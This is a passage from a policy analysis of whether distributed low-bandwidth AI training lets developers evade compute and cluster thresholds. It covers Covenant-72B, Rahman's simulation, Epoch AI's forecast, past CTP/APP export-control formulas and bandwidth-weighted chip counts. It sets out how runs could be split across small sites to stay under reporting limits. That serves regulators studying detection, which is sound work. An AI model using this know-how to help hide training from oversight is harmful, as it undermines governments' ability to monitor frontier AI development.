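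The researchers concluded that the method improves with scale, and tested this on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. With two copies, it did slightly better than the traditional method at both sizes. With four copies, its loss was about 0.3 per cent higher than the traditional method's at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so the gap had stopped shrinking. The settings may be partly responsible, because the researchers predicted them for the 4 and 10 billion parameter models instead of searching for the best ones. They report no eight-copy run at either of those sizes.

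A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If the pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a run on a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

The newer experiments use larger models but only slightly more copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched the traditional method fairly closely with eight copies of models of up to 9 billion parameters. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while the score on text tasks barely changed. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce this drop.

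### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test over ordinary internet connections, in which a 72-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 contributors took part during the run, with about 17 in an average round. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program scored each contributor's update by checking whether it improved the model on a small sample of data, and a blockchain handled coordination and rewards.

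Each contributor trained for 30 steps and then sent a heavily compressed update. Out of every 4,096 values, the software sent only the 64 largest. Each of these took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so the average for the whole model was

64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

The software kept the values it had left out and added them to later updates, which probably helps explain why such severe compression worked. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues simply reduced every value to 2 bits, evaluation loss rose by 32 per cent.

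Lidin and colleagues describe this as more than 146-fold compression, which is correct if the original values have 32 bits. Compared with 16-bit values, it is about 73-fold. The 800 GB in the opening example assumes 16-bit values, so sending them with this method at 100 Mbit/s would take about 15 minutes, not the 7 minutes that 146-fold compression would give. That is still short enough if the sites exchange data only every few hours.

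The reported speed is harder to explain. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in an earlier run of this kind, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. But each compressed update is about 2 GB, and Lidin and colleagues assume download speeds of no more than 500 Mbit/s. At that speed, a contributor would need about 10 minutes to download the updates of 19 others, and the chips would be computing about two-thirds of the time. The contributors may have had faster connections. The training evidently worked, but the 94.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of what a 500 Mbit/s connection allows.

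The finished model is comparable to Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. It scored higher on two of seven standard tests and lower on the other five. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1 against Llama 2's 65.6. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much data, and the two models' data and methods differed, so the scores do not isolate the effect of slow links.

Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what the MIRI draft would allow in a single run. In May 2026 he still considered it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Each contributor needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents at the rate Rahman uses for that generation. Every contributor would therefore have had a covered chip cluster at one address, so the run doesn't show that nodes below the MIRI limit can train a large model. None of the contributors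 would have come close to the executive order's reporting threshold, since twenty of them together had less than half a per cent of it.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman published his model on 28 May 2026 to find out how much further the method could go. He imagines a well-funded developer that keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents while a regulator looks for undeclared training. Each node has a 100 Mbit/s connection with a 100-millisecond delay. The delay hardly matters, because each transfer takes thousands of times longer.

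The run can last up to 740 days. This comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The length of the longest worthwhile training run depends on the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a developer does better by waiting and starting a shorter run with newer equipment. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow hardware improvement to 6 per cent a year, software improvement to 50 per cent and spending growth to 3 per cent, which raises the limit in this model to about two years.

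The simulation starts with the operations that the chips perform and reduces them by the distributed efficiency, η. This gives the local-equivalent compute, meaning the amount that would have the same effect in a single cluster. Four factors multiply to give η:

| Factor | Source of the loss | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates are less accurate | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
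| η_rep | Averaging many copies trained on different data | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Compressing the data that passes between nodes when one copy is spread over several | 1 if each copy fits in one node |

The third factor causes most of the loss. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. Two copies of the model may descend parallel valleys, and the average of their positions may be on the hill between them.

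A further penalty, χ, applies if the model is too small for the amount of training. For a fixed amount of computation, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A small node can't hold a large model, so a developer with many nodes trains a small model on far more tokens per parameter. Multiplying the local-equivalent compute by χ gives the quality-adjusted compute, which is what an efficient single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

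The results below show the cheapest hardware that reaches each target. Costs include servers and networking but not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
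| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training with hardware below every proposed limit on clusters. The executive order would not have counted any of these networks as a cluster, since they fail its tests for location, network speed and size. Under the MIRI draft's joint-use test, two nodes that train a model together are a covered cluster, so the developer would already be breaking the rule and the difficulty would be detecting the violation. The EU AI Act and SB 53 apply to models however the developer arranges its hardware, so splitting the chips would not remove the developer's duties under those laws, but it would leave officials without a cluster report to compare with the developer's own account.

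Laws also count the operations a developer actually performs, whereas Rahman measures his targets in local-equivalent compute, which is lower. In the 34-node case, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get the benefit of 10^25 local ones, so the developer would cross the EU threshold well before the end of the run.

### The cost at different bandwidths

Rahman also calculated the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute over connections of different speeds.

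| Connection of each node | Nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Chinese average (47 Mbit/s upload) | 38 | $34 million | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| US average (57 Mbit/s upload) | 34 | $31 million | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
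| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |

The rows are not quite equivalent, because the quality-adjusted figures vary by a factor of about two, but the cost changes little between an average home connection and 100 Mbit/s. It rises steeply at lower speeds, more than tripling between 47 and 30 Mbit/s. A networking test low enough to count average home connections would cover much of the internet. Rahman also rejects capping connection speeds as a remedy, because it would restrict ordinary broadband to far below its current speed.

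A faster connection still helps the developer, because going from 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s more than halves the cost and the number of sites. Rahman estimates that training across nodes at 100 Mbit/s costs about three times as much as training in one cluster.

### How reliable the results are

The smallest case depends little on distributed training, because one node can do most of the computation in about two years. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a node of 16 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. Rahman's figures imply that chips run at about 40 per cent of their maximum rate instead of 50, but one node would still complete four-fifths of that computation in 740 days.

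Reaching the same target in six months instead of 740 days would take roughly four times as many chips, and probably more, because efficiency falls as the number of copies rises. Rahman writes that his configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. This is hard to reconcile with his table, which lists the cheapest hardware that reaches each target in 740 days. In six months, two nodes would reach about a third of 10^24 FLOP, and 34 nodes about a quarter of 10^25.

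In the largest case, $3.8 billion of hardware yields 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, which equals Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Software has improved since then, so the same amount of compute would now produce a better model. The developer spends 124 times as much as in the 34-node case for about three times the quality-adjusted compute. Rahman considers the penalty too harsh for slightly overtrained models, which developers often prefer because small models are cheaper to run. This objection hardly applies here, because the model would get 51 times the most efficient amount of training.

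The same 75,000 chips would be far more useful together. In one cluster, at 40 per cent of their maximum 8-bit rate for 740 days, they would perform

75,296 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (740 × 86,400) ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

which is 38 times the local-equivalent compute of the scattered version. The distributed efficiency of 0.39 explains a factor of only about 2.5. The other factor of 15 is presumably time that chips spend waiting, because in this configuration each copy of the model is spread over two nodes, which have to pass intermediate results over the internet within every step. For the 34-node case, where each node holds a whole copy, the same calculation gives a penalty of only 2.7.

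The largest case also needs an implausible amount of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 180-billion-parameter model would need around 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Rahman assumes the developer has enough data without repeating any, and acknowledges that this is generous. He refers to tens of trillions of tokens, but his figures imply several times that.

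The efficiency factors come from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. He believes his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, but accepts that precise values above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. Under more cautious assumptions about compressing data sent between nodes, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes falls by about half.

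The 34-node case requires much less extrapolation, with about twice as many copies as the experiments and a model ten times as large. Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.5-fold loss for eight copies provides a rough check. If the loss continued to grow at the same rate, 34 copies would halve the useful computation, whereas Rahman's model reduces it to 37 per cent. Both estimates rely heavily on the experiments by Charles and colleagues and would share any error in them. The 34-node result is probably correct to within a factor of a few. The 4,706-node result mainly shows that very large runs on very small nodes become extremely wasteful.

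### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that independent developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. These developers' largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their largest active network could do 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a 300th of what a leading datacenter could.

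These projects have grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for the largest models. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up with the largest models in five and a half years. To estimate whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On this basis, training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, and the current growth rate could last three to six years.

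Epoch AI's forecast covers volunteers and small companies in a market where anyone with enough money would build a datacenter, because it is more efficient. Rahman considers a developer that has the money but also has a reason to avoid building one. A strict treaty could create that reason, so the forecast is most reassuring where rules on clusters are light.

Open projects could also pass a fixed limit while remaining far behind the largest companies. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute for open projects keeps growing 20-fold a year, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP about three months after Covenant-72B and the EU's 10^25 about a year after it. This growth rate is based on a small number of projects, so the dates are very rough. But most of these developers publish what they do, and a regulator could approach them directly.

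### Whether concentrated ownership is enough

If small sites are hard to find, a regulator could monitor chip owners instead. A few companies buy most of the advanced chips, and a distributed run needs more of them than a run on a single cluster. Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate frontier training relatively easily while only a handful of the biggest companies can afford it.

The argument that governments would detect such training is strongest for large runs. Rahman expects governments to notice private purchases as large as the 625-node case requires, at least in market economies. He compares this to catching people who split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Hundreds of sites would also need many technicians, any of whom could report the project.

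Officials can locate most chips because ownership is concentrated, but this helps much less with small runs, since a limit of 10^25 FLOP depends on the tiny remainder. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The 4,706-node case would use about 0.5 per cent of that, and the 34-node case about 0.0035 per cent. If a register traced 99 per cent of all chips, the remaining 157,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for two networks of 4,706 nodes or nearly 300 networks of 34 nodes.

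Cloud companies own many of the chips that other developers train on, and a register of owners would list only the cloud company for those chips. The register would need customer checks like those in SB 1047 to show that one customer was renting small groups of machines from several providers.

Rahman expects that a determined developer could make a distributed network hard to recognise from outside, so he favours chip records, whistleblowers and inspections over monitoring internet traffic. He rates a chip register that can verify locations as highly effective against private developers but only moderately effective against states. He gives whistleblower programmes a high rating against private developers but a low one against states, because an informant in another country is hard to reach or protect. There is a precedent for short-notice inspections: the United States and Russia carried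 out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one site could reveal others, but inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time because the training run can continue without one of them.

The register would take years to complete. Chips already in use have no built-in means of verifying their location, and most cannot be upgraded to add one. Until those chips wear out, officials would have to rely on sales records and what owners declare.

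## Counting chips by the bandwidth that joins them

A networking test treats a link as either fast enough to join two groups of chips or irrelevant. A bandwidth-weighted count would replace that choice with a sliding scale, on which each chip counts for more or less according to how fast it is linked to the others:

total = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … + wₙ × cₙ

Here c is a chip's capacity in H100-equivalents and w is its weight, from 0 for a chip with no connection to the rest up to 1 for a chip on a full-speed datacenter network. The regulator would compare the total with the size threshold and not need a separate networking test.

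The executive order, SB 1047, the Commerce proposal and the MIRI draft all count each chip at full value or leave it out. Rahman calculates a distributed efficiency, which is the right kind of number for a bandwidth weight, but he uses it to predict what a network of sites could train, not to decide what an owner must register. It is unclear whether anyone else has proposed a bandwidth weight for AI chips. Governments have used weighted counts for other things, including computers in the 1990s.

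In nuclear safeguards, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency measures uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more in "effective kilograms", the mass multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 5 per cent enrichment come to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, while the same mass at 90 per cent comes to 81. This lets the agency use one total for materials that differ greatly in how useful they are for a weapon. The method suits uranium because enrichment is a property of the material. Inspectors can measure it from a sample, and an owner needs an enrichment plant to raise it. A chip's bandwidth, by contrast, depends on the cables and switches around it, which its owner can replace.

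### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, American officials decided which computers needed an export licence partly by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). They worried that powerful computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield. The instructions for calculating CTP appear in a version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export control list, that dates from around 2001.

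An exporter began by working out the theoretical performance (TP) of each processor from its arithmetic speed and the length of its numbers. A processor that handled 32-bit numbers got two-thirds of the credit of one that did 64-bit arithmetic at the same speed. The exporter then added the processors together, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Processors that shared one memory each had a coefficient C of 0.75 after the first. For processors with separate memories, C combined two discounts. One depended on how many processors there were: C started at 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd and fell to 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. The other, k, depended on the links:

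k = min(S ÷ 20 MB/s, 1)

S is the combined maximum speed of the data channels connected to a processor. A processor with an S of 10 MB/s got half its normal coefficient, and one with an S of 20 MB/s or more got the full coefficient.

As an exception, the exporter could not apply the link discount to any of the first 12 processors that was rated above 50 Mtops. *Category 4* gives no reason for this, but the exception stopped sellers from lowering the rating of a small, powerful machine by slowing its links.

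Suppose a system had 100 processors of 6,000 Mtops each, with separate memories and a specially designed network. The table shows the weights at two link speeds.

| Processors | Weight at 20 MB/s or more | Weight at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd to 12th | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 13th to 32nd | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 65th to 100th | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Sum of all 100 weights | 59.65 | 34.45 |
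| CTP of the system | 357,900 Mtops | 206,700 Mtops |

A plain sum would be 600,000 Mtops. Halving the link speed lowers the rating by 42 per cent, but doubling the speed from 20 to 40 MB/s does not change the rating.

The type of network mattered more than its speed. Exporters did not add together processors that communicated over a local area network, a wide area network or any connection that relied on software. The same 100 processors on an office network would have counted as 100 separate computers of 6,000 Mtops each. CTP took link speed into account only when the type of connection allowed processors to be added together.

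### Why the formula fell behind

Computers quickly outgrew the limits. A machine rated at 195 Mtops counted as a supercomputer until a rule change described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). Ten years later, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the control threshold rose from 28,000 to 190,000 Mtops in a single step that December.

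Officials could raise a limit without changing the formula, but the formula had a fixed threshold of 20 MB/s, at which a link earned full weight. That is 160 Mbit/s, about half the average American download speed in 2026. The threshold was already low around 2001, when the same chapter of the control list restricted equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 GB/s, over 60 times as fast, yet links between those two speeds all earned the same weight. An outdated networking test lets in too many links, and the CTP formula had this problem because almost any purpose-built network came to earn full weight.

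Meanwhile buyers were building powerful systems from cheap parts. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were clustering lower-end machines to get more computing power, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that controls on single large machines would become less and less effective if anyone could cluster ordinary ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, objected that a static measure worked badly for clusters, grids and computers joined over the internet. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, complained that Mtops ignored how the processors were connected. The formula did include a link factor, but nearly every purpose-built network had reached its maximum value, so officials could learn very little from it.

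CTP was also hard to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and that even experts with those details disagreed about the answer.

The government considered a formula that gave more weight to links. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the alternatives suggested since 1999 ranged from counting processors to more rigorous formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The bureau rejected all of them because they "raised definitional problems" or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. The bureau did not explain the definitional problems in the notice, but they may well have resembled the disputes over ports, directions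 and installed speeds that make the networking tests for AI clusters hard to apply.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States and Japan proposed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinated controls on exports with military uses. The group adopted it in December 2005, and the United States put it into effect the following April. The formula is

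APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. A vector processor has built-in instructions for working on long lists of numbers at once. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

These weights also reflect efficiency. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the 0.9 on the share of peak performance that vector machines achieved in practice, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation for everything else. CTP had overrated ordinary processors relative to vector machines, partly because it gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips did well. The new formula ignores short numbers and has no link factor.

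The yes-or-no test for networks survived. The bureau's guide tells exporters to add up all the processors on a proprietary high-speed network, but to stop at a single node if the nodes communicate over an industry standard such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. Its worked examples show how much this matters. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 AMD processors is rated at

0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 = 1.6 WT

which is twice the control level of 0.75 WT. A cluster of four-processor servers with the same processor speed, joined by Ethernet, is rated at

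0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 = 0.006 WT

however many servers it contains. With 1,024 processors it would do as much arithmetic as the Cray at a 256th of the rating. Another example is a large SGI machine, the Altix 4700, whose 10,240 processors are divided into 20 nodes. InfiniBand and Ethernet join the nodes, so only 512 processors count.

The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately left out cheap clusters. Chinese systems built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and the government did not believe it could control parts that anyone could buy. It wanted to concentrate on specialised machines that few companies made. Advanced AI chips also come from few companies, but they often communicate over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Under the 2006 interpretation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s connected by either network would have the same rating as one of its eight-chip servers.

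APP stayed in use for more than one generation of computers. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, a US rule that put later changes into effect, raised the APP control level again. The limit had to rise. One H100 performs up to 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which comes to about 20 WT, or 27 times the level set in 2006.

### Two weights for 34 sites

A bandwidth-weighted count for AI chips would need an answer to a question that CTP settled by starting with the fastest processor. Most chips have a very fast link to their neighbours and a slow one to other sites, so the total depends on which link sets the weight. Take Rahman's network of 34 sites, each with 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbit/s connection. The simplest weight is proportional to bandwidth, with 400 Gbit/s as full value, so a 100 Mbit/s link earns

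0.1 ÷ 400 = 0.00025

If each chip's fastest link sets its weight, every chip counts fully and the total is 544. If the slow outside link sets the weight for every chip, the total is 0.14, and an owner with 16 H100-equivalents could make nearly all of them disappear by joining a network. The sensible reading follows CTP. It counts one site in full and discounts the others:

16 + (33 × 16 × 0.00025) = 16.13

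The other 33 sites together add about an eighth of a chip to the count. They would add even less if the 16 chips at each site shared its 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth.

The second weight is the distributed efficiency from Rahman's simulation, which is 0.37 for this network. It applies to all the chips:

34 × 16 × 0.37 ≈ 201

The two totals differ by a factor of more than 12 because the proportional weight compares a site's connection with a datacenter's, while the efficiency weight estimates how much of the chips' work is still useful over that connection.

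The next table applies both weights to larger and smaller networks. The counts are calculated from Rahman's results, but he does not propose them as a rule. The last column shows how much each additional H100-equivalent adds as the network grows from the size in the row above.

| Sites | Plain total | Proportional weight | Efficiency | Efficiency-weighted total | Weight of the added chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
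| 2 | 32 | 16.0 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 112 | 16.0 | 0.60 | 67 | 0.52 |
| 34 | 544 | 16.1 | 0.37 | 201 | 0.31 |
| 101 | 1,616 | 16.4 | 0.26 | 417 | 0.20 |
| 625 | 9,850 | 18.2 | 0.15 | 1,501 | 0.13 |

The proportional count is nearly the same for two sites as for 625. It exceeds the MIRI limit in every row, but only because each site already has 16 H100-equivalents or very close to it. An owner who kept 15 at each of 34 sites would have a count of 15.1, below the limit, and would lose only a sixteenth of the hardware.

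With the efficiency weight, two sites of 16 already exceed the limit by more than half. The last column also somewhat resembles CTP's falling coefficients, which is a useful coincidence. CTP discounted processors for slow links and for their number, and the second discount matters more in low-communication training. Rahman ran a case of 34 sites with the average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s and another with 100 Mbit/s, and the efficiency rose from 0.364 to 0.370. A weight proportional to bandwidth would have risen by 75 per cent.

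Ideally, two networks with the same count could do the same amount of training. Rahman's results include three networks that reach roughly 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in the same time: 16 sites at 1 Gbit/s, 34 at 100 Mbit/s and 38 on average Chinese connections. Their plain totals are 256, 544 and 608. The efficiency weight brings all three to about 200, as expected, because he calculated the efficiency from what each network could achieve. The proportional weight gives 16.6, 16.1 and 16.1, which are also close together but don't reflect that the networks can do 12 times as much training as one site.

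A regulator could try to fix the proportional weight by lowering the speed at which a link gets full value. To give a 100 Mbit/s link a weight of 0.37, full value would have to start at about 270 Mbit/s, not far above CTP's 160 Mbit/s. Any good office connection would then receive full weight, and the count would be close to a plain total.

The efficiency weight has a different weakness at the top of the range, where it leaves out most of the time that chips seem to spend waiting for one another. Rahman gives the network of 4,706 sites an efficiency of 0.39, higher than for 625 sites, because two nodes share each copy of the model, which leaves fewer copies to average for each chip. The weighted total would be almost 30,000, about 15 times the roughly 2,000 H100s that a single cluster would need for the same training.

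### A hall, two campuses and an inference fleet

The same weights give very different results for other kinds of systems. In the table, the hall holds 60,000 H100s on a 400 Gbit/s network. The two campuses are the sites with 95,000 H100s each, joined by ten fibre pairs that carry roughly 500,000 Gbit/s. The inference fleet has the same hardware and connections as the 625-site network but only answers requests. These totals are also illustrative calculations.

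| System | Plain total | Proportional weight | Efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Two joined campuses | 190,000 | 190,000 or 96,250 | About 190,000 |
| Inference fleet | 9,850 | 18 | About 1,500 |

Every chip in the hall has a full-speed connection, and both weights are 1. A faster network would not raise the count, just as links above 20 MB/s did not raise a computer's CTP.

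For the two campuses, the proportional count depends on how the regulator treats a shared link. If the weight compares the whole link with 400 Gbit/s, the second campus counts in full, because the fibres carry far more than that. But if the regulator divides the link's bandwidth among the 95,000 chips that share it, each gets about 5.3 Gbit/s and a weight of 0.013. The second campus then adds only 1,250 chips, and the total of 96,250 is below the executive order's threshold of about 101,000. The owner would avoid the rule even though the link is more than good enough for training.

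Dividing the bandwidth among the chips misjudges what they need, because each campus can combine the corrections from all its own chips and send a single set to the other. For Llama's 405-billion-parameter model, that exchange would take about 14 milliseconds, against a training step of 26 seconds. The campuses could therefore exchange corrections after every step. Rahman's model would then apply no penalty for copies drifting apart, so nearly all of the 190,000 chips would do useful work. A proportional weight based on the whole link's bandwidth would get this case right, but it would also give full weight if a single 400 Gbit/s cable joined the campuses, even though that cable would take 16 seconds to carry the same data.

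The weights reduce the inference fleet's count the most. Its useful capacity is the plain total of 9,850, because each site can answer requests without communicating with the others, so distance doesn't matter. The efficiency weight leaves out 85 per cent of that total, and the proportional weight leaves out almost all of it. These low counts are arguably right for a rule that covers only pretraining, which the fleet would do poorly, but they are wrong for a rule about how many copies of a capable model someone can run. Reinforcement learning falls between these two cases because it is partly inference.

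### The advantages of a sliding scale

The best argument for weights is that no single link speed decides whether chips are counted together. A company might have two halls of 60,000 H100s each, joined by one cable. With a proportional weight, its total would be 75,000 if the cable ran at 100 Gbit/s, 90,000 at 200 and 120,000 at 400, so buying slightly slower equipment for commercial reasons would lower the total only slightly. Under the executive order's test, the same company would have had two clusters of 60,000 at 100 Gbit/s and one of 120,000 at any higher speed.

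Weighting would still let a small change in network speed decide whether an owner has to report. With the size threshold at about 101,000 H100s, this company would have to report once its cable exceeded about 273 Gbit/s, and it could avoid that by running the cable at 200 Gbit/s. Most owners would gain less from a small change than they would without weighting, but an owner just above the threshold may need only a small change. Weighting also gives owners a reason to slow their networks at every speed. When the export rules restricted chips with links of 600 GB/s or more, NVIDIA had a reason to slow its links to below that figure and no further, whereas under a proportional weight each further reduction would lower the count again.

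Weights could also spare owners whose machines have little to do with one another. The university with eight H100s in each of three departments, joined at 10 Gbit/s, has a plain total of 24. With a proportional weight its count is

8 + (16 × 10 ÷ 400) = 8.4

which is comfortably below MIRI's 16. The efficiency weight is less forgiving. Rahman estimates an efficiency of 0.82 for 16 sites at 1 Gbit/s, and three sites with ten times the bandwidth should do at least as well, so the university would have a count of about 20 or more and would need to register.

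This is a serious problem for counting chips by bandwidth. The weight that exempts the university gives the developer's 34 cooperating sites a count of 16.1, and the university is still covered under the weight that covers those sites. The university's links are a hundred times faster than the developer's, so bandwidth can't be used to separate the two cases, which differ in what the owners are doing with the machines.

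### Links that change and weights that age

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to produce a single number for each computer. These requirements are also reasonable for a count of AI chips, but weighting the count by bandwidth would make most of them hard to meet.

A chip count based on bandwidth would be hard to audit because links are easy to change. The bureau's guide covers computers that can run faster once the customer pays a fee. If only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the extra speed, the exporter rates the machine as shipped, then calculates a new rating if the speed is later unlocked. A datacenter operator, by contrast, can speed up a port without anyone's help. An export rating also has to be right only on the day of sale, while an owner's duty to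 register lasts as long as the machines exist.

Small sites would be harder still. Rahman points out that each holds hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the price of a better internet connection is trivial, and that there are too many broadband customers to audit. In his simulation, a site can contribute to a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic. An inspector would find a very slow link by measuring the traffic, or an ordinary broadband connection by checking the contract.

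Special hardware might eventually help. Rahman describes a proposal called the "Fixed set", in which chips would communicate at high bandwidth only within a group that authorities had approved in advance. If it worked, a chip's fast connections would be almost as stable as uranium's enrichment level. But the chips in use today have neither this feature nor location verification.

The efficiency weight would avoid some of these difficulties because it depends little on the exact speed of a link. But it also depends on software, including how often the sites exchange data, how they compress it and how large a model they train. The owner chooses all of these and can change them during a run. A regulator would have to assume the best known methods, and those keep improving. Rahman's simulator originally assumed that developers could compress their updates 16-fold. After a single published experiment,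 Covenant-72B, achieved 146-fold compression with little loss, he raised the assumption to 150-fold. Legislators could not revise a statutory weight every time methods improved, and a developer with an unpublished method would still do better than the weight assumed.

A proportional weight would also become outdated. As equipment got faster, more links would count at full weight, as happened with CTP, and better algorithms would make links still below full weight more useful than their weights indicated.

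### Which sites to add up

Any weighted count needs a list of chips to apply the weights to, and bandwidth does not supply one. Nearly every computer has some connection to nearly every other. If a regulator added up every AI chip in the world, using Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, even the tiny proportional weight for a 100 Mbit/s connection would give

15.7 million × 0.00025 ≈ 3,900

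so the owner of one H100 at home would exceed MIRI's limit more than 200 times over. With the efficiency weight of 0.37 the figure would be 5.8 million, although nobody has tested such a weight on anything like that many sites.

CTP and APP avoided this by excluding ordinary networks. That worked for a government that had given up on controlling cheap clusters, but the same exclusion would leave out both the 34 sites and most large AI datacenters. A rule for AI chips would have to limit the list some other way, for instance to machines that share an owner or work on the same job.

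Such a limit would catch most oversized networks without bandwidth weighting. If officials could show that the 34 sites belonged to one developer or were training one model, they could compare the sites' total of 544 H100-equivalents with the limit of 16. Weighting would reduce that total to about 200, which is still well above the limit. It would matter only for networks whose unweighted total is above the limit and whose weighted total is below it, such as two cooperating sites with nine H100-equivalents each, which total 18 before weighting and about 14 after. To exempt those few owners, a regulator would have to measure or estimate the bandwidth of everyone else's links too.

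## Memory limits, joint-use tests and totals by owner

A bandwidth weight can't distinguish a university's three servers from a developer's 34 cooperating sites, so other repairs use different measures. MIRI adopted one of these, a memory limit, in April 2026, after simulations showed how much small sites could train together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a group of chips now counts as a covered chip cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing rate or accelerator memory, the memory built into AI chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of it. The draft's tests for location, bandwidth and joint use stayed the same.

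### Why memory limits the model

A parameter takes up far more memory during training than when the finished model answers requests. A common training method stores the parameter and its correction as 16-bit numbers, a second copy of the parameter in 32 bits, and two 32-bit running averages that help determine the next change:

2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter

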